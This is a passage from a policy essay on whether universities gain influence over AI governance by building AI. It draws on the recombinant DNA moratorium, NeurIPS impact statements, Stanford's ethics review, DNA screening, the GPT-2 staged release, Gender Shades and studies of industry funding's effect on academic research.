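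In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on this scheme, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. The agency began relaxing them a few years later, after the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared.

Building the technology clearly helped the scientists. They knew which experiments would soon be possible, and other biologists could see that these scientists were giving up their own work. But they gained their influence by stopping together, which only people doing the work can do. Pollack, who first raised the alarm, was not making recombinant DNA himself.

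Several conditions made agreement easier than it would be in AI. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974. Public money paid for most of them in the United States, so the NIH could withhold funding. No products were on sale yet, and Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded only in 1976. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, reports that researchers from nearly 500 organisations had papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020. Frontier AI development is more concentrated, with OpenAI, Google and Alibaba releasing 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025, but these companies do not depend on research grants, so no science agency can stop them by refusing one.

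The NIH's 1976 guidelines on gene splicing did not bind privately funded laboratories. That year Harvard announced plans for a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The city councillors of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had never spliced a gene, responded by holding public hearings, declaring their own moratorium and appointing a panel of local residents, none of them a molecular biologist. In 1977, on the panel's advice, the council applied the NIH rules to every laboratory in the city, including the private ones that the scientists had left out.

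### Rules attached to papers and grants

AI researchers have tried attaching rules to publication. In 2020 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. About 10 percent of the papers in effect opted out, for instance by calling the statement "not applicable", which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. Words for good outcomes appeared more often than words for bad ones. In a separate survey of authors, just under half of respondents had spent less than an hour on the statement.

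Academics did not take the statements more seriously than company researchers did. Of the papers with only academic authors, 11 percent opted out, compared with 7 percent of those with only company authors, though only 122 papers were in the company group. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors say whether they have discussed possible negative effects, and ethics reviewers could now recommend against a paper. Ashurst and colleagues attributed much of the 2020 rule's weakness to incentives, since authors had little to gain from a careful statement and no particular standard to meet. They also thought one year was too short a trial to judge the idea. Some authors did use the unlimited space to think hard about misuse.

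Stanford attached a similar requirement to grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Applicants must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. They receive no money until they have been through the Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel from several disciplines comments on the plan and often asks for changes. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that the panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. By November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160, from over 250 researchers seeking $67 million in total, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) advice to the National Science Foundation.

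The panel can change a project before it is built. In one case, researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor who used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers then consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for help. This led the reviewers to write a framework on misuse of AI in biomedicine.

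In the first year the panel asked 16 teams to revise their plans. All of them said they would go through the process again voluntarily, and 67 percent said it had influenced their research design, The Stanford Daily reported. These are the opinions of people who might want another grant from the same institute, but they compare well with an hour's work on a NeurIPS statement. A philosopher, a political scientist and a medical ethicist helped a computer scientist found the review, so running one doesn't require a team of AI developers.

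The review covers only applicants for this money, and reviewers mostly look for harm from the use of a particular tool. They raised concerns about bias in 80 percent of HAI projects, misuse in 61 percent and loss of privacy in 45 percent. The list of the most common concerns does not include whether a project would bring more powerful AI sooner. A doctoral student with a plan for cheaper training could pass the review by promising to check the model for bias.

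### Protein design and missing viruses

Protein designers use AI to invent molecules not found in nature for vaccines and drugs. The same tools might help someone design a toxin. One of the leading groups is the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, whose director, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The institute held a safety meeting for the field in October 2023. The meeting led to a public pledge in 2024, announced in UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, to avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse.

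More than 170 heads of research teams have signed a pledge to report worrying research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. GeekWire noted that the early signatories included no researchers from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold program predicts the shapes of proteins. In January 2025, Rosetta Commons (2025), a network of laboratories that develop protein-design software, described a workshop in Washington on putting the pledge into practice.

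The promise about DNA has since become a condition of federal funding. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the terms. Suppliers will have to use federally verified software to check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, it leaves out privately funded laboratories, which two bills in Congress would cover.

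The protein designers were probably a minor cause of this. DNA companies had already formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders. The White House ordered an earlier screening framework in the same month as the 2023 meeting, before anyone had signed the pledge, although its science office did send people to the meeting. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to security concerns in both parties, support from industry and a series of biosecurity incidents.

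Baker signed a June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it, as did DNA suppliers, former defence officials, a law professor and an economist. The requirement would place little burden on the AI companies, since the duty to screen and keep records would fall on DNA suppliers.

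Academics needed AI tools for their contribution to the safety screening of DNA and RNA orders. A new protein may do the same damage as a known toxin but have a sequence that screening software does not recognise. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes a joint effort by researchers in several sectors, including Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, to make screening work against AI-designed proteins. The researchers needed design tools to find the weakness, but they could use existing ones.

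Evo 2 is a clearer example of a rule that only a model's builders could make. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released this DNA model in 2025 with researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, other universities and Nvidia. It learns by predicting nucleotides instead of words. The developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of the training data so that the model would be poor at designing them. They had done the same for the first Evo in early 2024. Later that year, the company EvolutionaryScale removed viral and toxin sequences from the training data of an open protein model, though it may have decided to do so independently.

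But anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested the effect of training a 7-billion-parameter version on the kind of viral sequences its developers had excluded. It found that further training can restore some of the missing ability, so filtering may give only limited protection. The developers set a sensible precedent by excluding these sequences, but publishing the weights made the exclusion easier to undo.

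### Students who copied GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version. It held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in case people used it to mass-produce misleading text, and planned to release larger versions in stages. Shevlane, who interviewed many of those involved, treats the rest of that year as a test of whether AI researchers could keep to such limits on release.

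In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The work had taken him about 200 hours. He used the code OpenAI had released, which he said was most of what he needed, and about $43,000 worth of computing that Google gave him. His model later turned out to be much worse than the original.

OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, called Leahy and explained how propagandists might use a model like GPT-2. Leahy took this seriously but still leaned towards publishing his own model. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, an organisation that studied safety in theory. Shlegeris said that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that it mattered more for researchers to get used to letting each other be cautious before far more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy changed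 his mind at once and did not release his model. Shlegeris had persuaded him without having built a competing model.

The restraint ended in August, when two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a model of the same size online. They too had free computing from Google, worth about $500,000, though Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the same work for under $10,000. He believed Google wanted papers that showed off its chips. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September, and OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November.

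Some academics did cooperate. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a similar model for generating fake news, to study how to detect it. They disagreed with OpenAI about the danger, but they didn't put their largest version online until September, and before then they sent it only to researchers who asked by email. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed a malicious user by four to seven months.

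Being able to build AI gave the students at Brown a great deal of influence over this rule, because they could end it. A norm of restraint needs everyone with the skill and the money to cooperate, so one group can break it. When a university trains more people to build large models, more people have to agree. Shevlane also points out that universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing, so they can't easily promise restraint on their researchers' behalf.

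In 2020, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that made open models, including GPT-J. He later ran Conjecture, whose staff wrote the warning against small accelerations.

### Openness at the leading companies

Openness is probably the most characteristic academic norm. Academics publish their methods and expect others to do the same. If any academic norm spread into industry as so many academics moved to companies, it should have been openness.

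For a while, building AI seemed to give academics a say in its rules. But in 2025, developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models and released it as open source for only four, according to Stanford HAI's latest AI Index. In 2020, they had withheld the code about as often as they had open-sourced it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. Companies publish the weights of many other models, but outsiders can't learn from the weights how the developer made the model.

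Researchers' own values don't explain the change very well. In the 2019 survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 84 percent of machine-learning researchers thought authors must always share a general description of their methods, while only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. Answers from university and company researchers did not differ significantly. Company researchers apparently agreed with academics about openness at the time, but their employers still became more secretive as the models grew more valuable and competition increased.

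Supporters of taking part could draw the opposite lesson. Openness may have declined because academics were no longer building the best systems, and the timing is consistent with that. But it seems unlikely that a few strong university models would have persuaded OpenAI to publish its code while it was competing with Google. Some people who fear faster progress also defend secrecy, and for them it was partly good that academics failed to keep AI research open.

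### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru changed what several companies sold without building a rival product. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they tested commercial software that classifies people in photographs as men or women. Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru had recently joined Microsoft Research. Microsoft was one of the companies they tested, but they used the same paid services as any customer.

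Existing collections of faces contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so to make the test fair they first gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by skin type and gender. The systems from all three companies they tested got the gender wrong for less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men, but for between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Since a coin toss would be wrong half the time, this was very poor for a product on sale.

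Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and added two companies for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
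| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies from the first audit had released new versions within about a year and a half of the original tests. Amazon and Kairos, which were added in the second audit, had error rates about as high as the other three had started with. This suggests that the three companies improved because of the publicity rather than a general improvement in the technology. The comparison is rough because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos before. The second audit also used the same photographs, so a company might have improved more on those faces than on others.

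The audit worked partly because the problem was embarrassing, easy to measure, and fixable with better data. Fixing it also made the companies' products more attractive to buyers. Getting a company to give up a product is much harder. In June 2020, IBM left the general facial-recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft limited sales to the police. But this happened during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, and the audits were only one of several pressures. More accurate face analysis can also make surveillance more effective, which was not what Buolamwini and Gebru wanted.

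Auditing also has limits. Outsiders could test these products because anyone could pay to use them, but checking a frontier model for dangerous abilities may require access that only its developer can grant.

### How much of the influence came from building

In these cases, building AI seems to explain less of academics' influence than other factors do. It was essential to excluding viruses from Evo 2. It also made the protein designers' pledge credible, though the pledge had little visible effect on the law. The Stanford review relied on a funder's money and a mixed panel, and Gender Shades relied on a well-designed test and bad publicity for the companies tested. The geneticists of 1974 are the best example for supporters of taking part, but a university that copied them would have to stop some of its AI work and persuade others to stop as well.

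When builders do write a rule, part of its benefit is reducing a danger they created. Leaving viruses out of Evo 2 reduced a risk that would not have existed if nobody had built the model. A precaution like this counts in favour of building only if other developers adopt it, or if someone less careful would have built the same thing. So far there is little evidence for either.

The argument for taking part is stronger than these cases suggest, for two reasons. First, private advice is rarely recorded, so a professor who talks a former student at Google out of a reckless release will not appear in any study. Second, auditors and reviewers have to learn about AI somewhere. Gebru had trained in computer vision at Stanford, in Fei-Fei Li's laboratory. A university that gave up all technical work on AI could rely on its existing expertise for a few years, but would then find it hard to train researchers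 like her. That is a reason to keep studying and testing models, and perhaps to train small ones, but a much weaker reason to help make the largest ones more capable.

Nearly all of these rules also concern how people use AI or what they release. None of them limits how capable a model may become, which matters most to people who expect a catastrophe. The closest was a staged release devised by a company, OpenAI, which delayed the spread of one model for a few months before two graduate students helped end it.

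## How funding, careers and prestige affect academics' judgement

Most academics who argue about whether universities should help build AI stand to gain or lose from the answer. Medical researchers call this a conflict of interest. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, defines the term as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement. Because the definition requires only a risk, a person can have a conflict of interest and still judge well.

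### How the rewards work

Researchers need papers to finish a doctorate, get a post and win promotion, and they need other people to cite those papers. A better training method attracts citations from people who use it. A researcher who withholds such a method because they think the world is safer without it has nothing from that work to put on a CV. Publishing therefore rewards academics for helping to develop AI, particularly through capabilities research.

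Grants push academics towards the work funders want. A ministry that hopes for a national AI industry will pay for stronger models, and a foundation worried about catastrophe will pay for safety research. Neither will pay someone to abstain from AI altogether. Public grants are also small compared with company budgets. At one point the US government was allocating $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

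Companies fill part of the gap with gifts, fellowships and computing credits, which are allowances to spend on the company's own machines or models. A gift may come with no conditions, but the professor will probably want another one next year. A group that writes its software for one company's service will find it hard to switch when the credits run out. Gifts and credits both encourage work that needs large models, and make it awkward to say that nobody should build them.

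A professor with a joint appointment at a university and a company gets a company salary, access to the company's chips and knowledge that outsiders lack. In return, he may need permission to publish, and criticising the company's main product means criticising his own colleagues. At the Vector Institute, an AI centre in Toronto, the faculty has included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia, and about a third of its funding came from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) noted in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that the institute had said little about ethical problems its funders caused, but they could not say whether the money was the reason.

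Students' job prospects may be the hardest incentive for a professor to resist, because she gains so little from them personally. About seven in ten new AI PhDs go into industry. A supervisor who cares about her students has a good reason to give them topics that companies hire for and to stay on friendly terms with those companies.

A successful AI group brings its university applicants, donors, research contracts and citations, which several international rankings count. Funders can also withdraw their money. Abdalla and Abdalla recall that Imperial Tobacco stopped sponsoring an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. If a board closed its AI group, the university would bear the whole loss, while the benefit, perhaps a few hours' delay in dangerous AI, would go to everyone.

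### Company money at AI conferences

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) measures how company funding relates to citations. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and uses their acknowledgements to identify who funded each one. Companies funded 4,801 of the papers, about 10 percent. The yearly share rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 4 percent in 2016 and 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

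Gnewuch and colleagues report that the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funder. Company money may not have caused this gap, because companies may pick researchers who were already doing well. The money may also have paid for chips that made better experiments possible. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and Gnewuch and colleagues do not make clear which years the comparison covers. They report a weak correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations. Squaring it shows that funding is associated with about 1.8 percent of the variation in citations, not the 13.3 percent they state.

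Some of their other results are weaker than they sound. They report that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding. They seem to have calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours the company-funded group, which was the smallest. Company-funded papers also cited one another about 2 percentage points more than average, which could be a sign of insularity, but the other two groups showed an even stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group.

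An ambitious doctoral student probably won't make these corrections. If company-funded papers appear to get twice as many citations as other papers, she has a reason to seek company funding, whatever explains the gap.

Acknowledgements also miss many ties. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) looked instead at author affiliations in 58,687 papers on language processing. They found at least one author with a company affiliation on 27.65 percent of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024.

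### Computing credits and closed models

Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, studied how funding relates to the AI models scientists use. They collected 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited at least one of 590 models. About four-fifths were in computer science, and the rest ranged from biology to the social sciences. They used language models to help identify who had funded each paper and whether its authors had only mentioned an AI model, used it unchanged, or extended it, for example by training it further. They then compared the papers, adjusting for field and year.

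Papers with only public funding were 5.0 percentage points more likely to involve an open-weight model than papers with no identified funder. Papers with only private funding, which here includes foundations, showed no detectable difference. Papers whose authors had received credits from a cloud or AI company were 3.8 points less likely to involve an open-weight model, while those whose authors had received donated hardware or supercomputer time were slightly more likely to. This makes sense if researchers can run any model on donated hardware but can spend a company's credits only on that company's service.

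The result for credits is fragile, though. It is based on 940 papers, and the difference shrinks to 1.9 points after adjusting for model size. Scientists who need the largest models, which are often closed, may be the ones who apply for credits. Among the 61,689 papers with full information on authors' countries, the difference is only 1.1 points and could be due to chance.

A scientist who uses a closed model depends on a company but does little to make AI more capable. Extending a model is closer to what worries people concerned about acceleration. About 13 percent of papers with no identified funder and no company co-author extended a model. The share was 6.3 percentage points higher with private funding alone and 4.7 points higher with public funding alone, and having a company co-author was associated with a further 2.7 points. If these associations reflect influence at all, replacing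 company money with public money would remove only a small part of the pressure to extend models.

### Selection and influence

Company money could change what a field studies even if no researcher changed her mind to please a funder. Suppose fifty laboratories work on making models cheaper to train and fifty on whether anyone should build them. Companies fund only the work on cheaper training, so those laboratories can take on twice as many students as the others. If students keep to their supervisors' topics, researchers on cheaper training will outnumber those on the other question by two to one in the next generation and four to one in the generation after that.

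*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how industrial selection worked in heart research. Drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became prominent in the field, and all of them could have been honest.

Some of the best figures on academics' ties to technology companies come from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. On 49 percent, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20 percent of the papers contained enough information for a reader to discover such a tie.

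Papers about users who share misinformation were more likely than other papers to have these ties, while papers about how the platforms work were less likely. That pattern would suit companies that want users to be blamed. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had changed researchers' interests or had chosen researchers whose interests already suited them. The same uncertainty applies to AI. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies finding that AI research covered fewer topics as companies did more of it, but the success of language models could explain that without any pressure from funders.

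Companies can also select researchers by controlling access. Meta let academics study its platforms' effects on the 2020 US election, but the two lead academics already had ties to the company, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". An academic who wants to test an unreleased frontier model could face similar terms.

### Sidepromising

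In *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, Jackson and Scott (2026) coined the word "sidepromising" for a habit they see in their own field, computer science. In sidepromising, researchers develop a harmful technology, justify it by benefits it might one day bring, and play down or ignore the harm.

Jackson and Scott's main example is the search-and-rescue robot. The phrase "search and rescue" appears in 155 papers from one leading robotics conference over 20 years. Much of the research is about finding people, often from a drone, and has little to do with rescuing them. An army or police force can use the same software to find people it wants to kill or arrest. One set of photographs for training rescue drones shows people running and people who seem to be hiding under cars. Jackson and Scott grant that a running person might be fetching help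 for an injured friend, but people also run and hide from drones they expect to hurt them.

Jackson and Scott blame the incentives more than the researchers. A rescue robot, for example, satisfies both academic reviewers, who want to see a benefit to society, and military funders such as DARPA (the US defence research agency), which provide much of the money.

A count of phrases doesn't show how many of these papers contributed to weapons, and some of them mention rescue only in passing. The definition also depends on the technology being harmful, which is what people disagree about with AI. Still, Jackson and Scott identify a weakness in some arguments for taking part. A professor who joins a company's project to make it more ethical is justifying her work by a benefit that hasn't happened yet, and academics have seldom gained that kind of influence by building AI.

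Their most unusual remedy is to set a deadline for authors' promises. If authors promise that a robot will help with rescues, they would have, say, eight years to cite evidence that it has, or the publisher would strike out the promise. A university could copy this by writing down, before it signs a partnership, which rule it expects to influence and by when. But it could not reject benefits just because they lie in the future, since the catastrophes that people warn about haven't happened either.

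### The tobacco comparison

In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, American tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health researchers. They set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that research was good, but most of the money went to subjects unrelated to tobacco's health effects. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and funded research into other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

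Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar pattern in technology companies, which put money into AI ethics in the late 2010s as public opinion turned against them. They looked up the computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received research money from a large technology company. Counting past jobs and support during their studies raised the figure to 84 percent. Another 118 professors had not published enough information to classify, so only 29 percent of all the professors were confirmed to have received research money.

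Among professors with known funding, 58 percent of those who had published on AI ethics had received such money, the same share as for AI professors in general. Abdalla and Abdalla treat this as a particular danger to AI ethics, but their figures suggest that companies did not single out ethicists at these four universities.

In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), Guest, van Rooij and their co-authors compare AI to cigarettes, combustion engines and social media, products that society adopted uncritically while scientists helped or stood by. They want universities to challenge the industry's claims, such as the claim that everyone must embrace AI because it is the future.

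Their June 2025 open letter to Dutch universities, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, also makes the tobacco comparison, but is mainly about the use of AI and ties to companies. The signatories ask universities to keep AI out of their software, ban it from student assignments and reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies, but they do not ask computer scientists to stop developing AI. They also say AI lacks the abilities companies advertise, which is nearly the opposite of Krueger's fear. That claim was harder to defend by late 2026, when METR credited AI with most of the speed-up in Anthropic's research.

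The comparison with tobacco companies works best for the choice of research topics. A company under threat of regulation can distract from awkward questions by paying for other research, without asking anyone to lie. The comparison is weaker on intent, because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their motives, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they have no such proof about technology companies. Some AI company staff, such as Hubinger at Anthropic, even say publicly that AI might kill everyone. Abdalla and Abdalla also accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

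Company money may be a bigger problem in AI than it was in medicine. Tobacco companies funded research mainly to create doubt about the harm their product did, whereas an AI company that funds academic research may also get a better product. And a lung specialist could refuse tobacco money and keep studying lungs, but an AI researcher may need a company's permission to examine its frontier models.

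### Rewards for doubt and for warnings

Academics can also gain respect by doubting that AI will advance quickly. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, nine of them academics. One professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, and that people assume anyone who isn't criticising doesn't know enough. A doctoral student said academics who talked about AI rapidly improving itself risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discussed it freely.

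If this pressure is common, academics will tend to understate how fast AI is advancing. METR estimated a year later that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the doubters had missed something, though a doubling is far from an explosion. Doubt could make a university more or less willing to help develop AI, because a professor who thinks AI is mostly hype isn't afraid of speeding it up but has less reason to spend the department's budget on it.

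Field and colleagues interviewed a small, non-random sample of nine academics. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited, across all groups, agreed to talk. Interviewees at companies pointed out that strong believers tend to leave universities for frontier labs, so the difference in opinion may partly reflect who stays at universities. One of the interviewers, Krueger, campaigns for a ban on more powerful AI, which gives him a stake in whether people take rapid progress seriously.

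A researcher who warns of catastrophe may lose respect in her own department, but she can gain attention from journalists and parliamentary committees, and money from foundations such as Open Philanthropy, which has long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. A safety laboratory also depends on its funders continuing to believe in the danger. These rewards are harder to count than company grants, because an invitation to address parliament doesn't appear in a paper's acknowledgements.

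Critics of AI's present harms also have an audience. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* points out that most academic work on AI ethics is negative, and considers philosophers' financial ties to AI companies a real but insignificant conflict of interest. The field's negative tone is only slightly reassuring, because philosophers could write hundreds of papers on biased algorithms and never ask whether anyone should build more powerful AI, a question that matters far more to the companies.

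### What a biased motive shows about an argument

A professor with a company grant may be right that universities should help build AI, just as a safety researcher may be right about the danger. Their motives matter more when other people can't check their arguments. Anyone can work through the equation for the value of a head start, so it doesn't matter who pays the person who wrote it. But if a professor says that her private advice stopped a reckless release, or that a model she tested under a confidentiality agreement is safe, others have to take her word for it.

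A conflict of interest makes an expert's advice less reliable, but not worthless. Suppose a board thinks a proposed partnership is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose also that an independent expert would approve 80 percent of good partnerships and 20 percent of bad ones, while an expert with company funding would approve 90 percent of good ones and 60 percent of bad ones. The independent expert's approval should raise the board's estimate that the partnership is good from 50 to 80 percent, while the funded expert's approval should raise it only to 60 percent. Disapproval from either expert should lower the estimate to 20 percent.

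Knowing about a conflict of interest also helps a reader decide what to check. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compared 31 reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Authors with food-industry ties reached conclusions favourable to the drinks in 18 of 22 reviews, while authors without such ties did so in one of nine. Yet only four of the 22 industry-linked reviews had favourable results, so at least 14 drew favourable conclusions from results that were unfavourable or unclear. Readers who knew about the ties could have avoided being misled by checking the results instead of trusting the conclusions.

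### Which safeguards work

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but a large experiment found that it had little effect on expert reviewers. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at a journal of emergency medicine. Only some reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest statements, and seeing them made no difference to what reviewers recommended. According to UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), this was probably because nobody had told the reviewers how to take a conflict into account.

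Authors also leave out ties they should disclose. Of the 227 social media papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties that the journals' rules covered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of academic editors and found that the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded the editors. The main language-processing conferences did not require a competing-interests statement when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote about them. Disclosure is still worth requiring, since researchers can't measure the effects of company money without knowing who received it.

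Philosophers are now debating what to do about their field's ties to industry. According to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), Cailin O'Connor told *Science* that these ties had grown greatly in five years. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Craig Callender ask journals to make authors disclose them. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, welcomed that but thought a rule against reviewing industry-connected work would be "something else entirely". Callender replied that they were asking only for transparency. He also mentioned an intermediate option used by the University of California, which can accept tobacco money but gives any offer a special review.

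A university could treat AI money the same way. Stanford's ethics review of AI grants is some evidence that a separate panel can change a project, though most of it comes from what applicants said afterwards. The panel would need authority over the partnership itself, because even a harmless project can be funded in a way that makes a department dependent on one company. Its members could come from outside the field, like the Cambridge residents who advised their council on gene splicing.

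Abdalla and Abdalla favour cutting financial ties, or at least severely restricting them. Limits on funding would reduce companies' power to choose which researchers they support, whereas disclosure would leave them free to choose. The sweetened-drink reviews support limits indirectly, by showing how differently authors with and without industry ties can interpret the evidence. But they don't show that the authors with ties would have reached other conclusions without the money. A ban could also deprive AI researchers of the access they need to test companies' models, which is partly why Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject a complete separation. They would rather have journals audit disclosures and require independent ethical approval for companies' experiments on people.

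## Whether universities should build frontier-scale models of their own

No university has a model as capable as OpenAI's or Google's. A university that built one could study it without needing a company's permission. Building one, probably with partners, would be the most ambitious way for a university to help develop AI, and supporters argue for it mainly as a check on the power of a few companies.

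### The Stanford and Konwinski proposals

In October 2025 four leaders of Stanford HAI, including Fei-Fei Li, argued that companies were abandoning the open science that modern AI grew out of. Meta had made drastic cuts to its main AI research unit, and DeepMind had introduced six-month embargoes on papers. The four wanted universities to take over this open research through centres on several continents, which would share computing power, data, models and staff. The centres would employ software engineers alongside academics from many disciplines. Only companies have large teams of that kind now, and the four thought students should work in such teams to learn how to develop large models.

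James Landay, one of the four, set a stricter condition in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). He wants universities to build leading-edge systems themselves and release the code, tools and training data (or a thorough account of that data) along with the weights. In January, Stanford HAI (2026) had announced that Stanford would develop open-source models with ETH Zurich and EPFL, the universities behind Apertus.

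Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, is spending $100 million of his own money on similar aims through the Laude Institute, which funds computing research. On 30 June 2026, the institute held a one-day meeting called Open Frontier in San Francisco. In *The AI frontier is closing*, Heath (2026) reported overwhelming concern among attendees about the power of the leading labs. His notes also included the view that AGI is overhyped, which gives people who hold it less reason to worry about speeding up AGI.

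The next day, Konwinski wrote in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the participants had resolved to create an open research commons and keep the frontier open. The commons would give researchers from many institutions frontier-scale computing, support staff and access to the best existing models. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would pay for it. He gave no budget or deadline.

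Since then, academics have gained more computing power but nothing that fits this description. In August the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs. In September it established an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme that gives researchers computing power, data and models. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (Gregory, 2026) reported that 15 universities in ten states formed a consortium in October to build and share large computers, having already invested $1 billion between them.

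Public schemes usually divide a supercomputer among many projects. Georgia Tech's Nexus, which NSF supported with $20 million, offers at least 90 percent of its capacity to scientists nationwide who apply, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*. This is sensible for drug discovery or neuroscience, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, so a committee that wanted to train one would have to turn away most other applicants.

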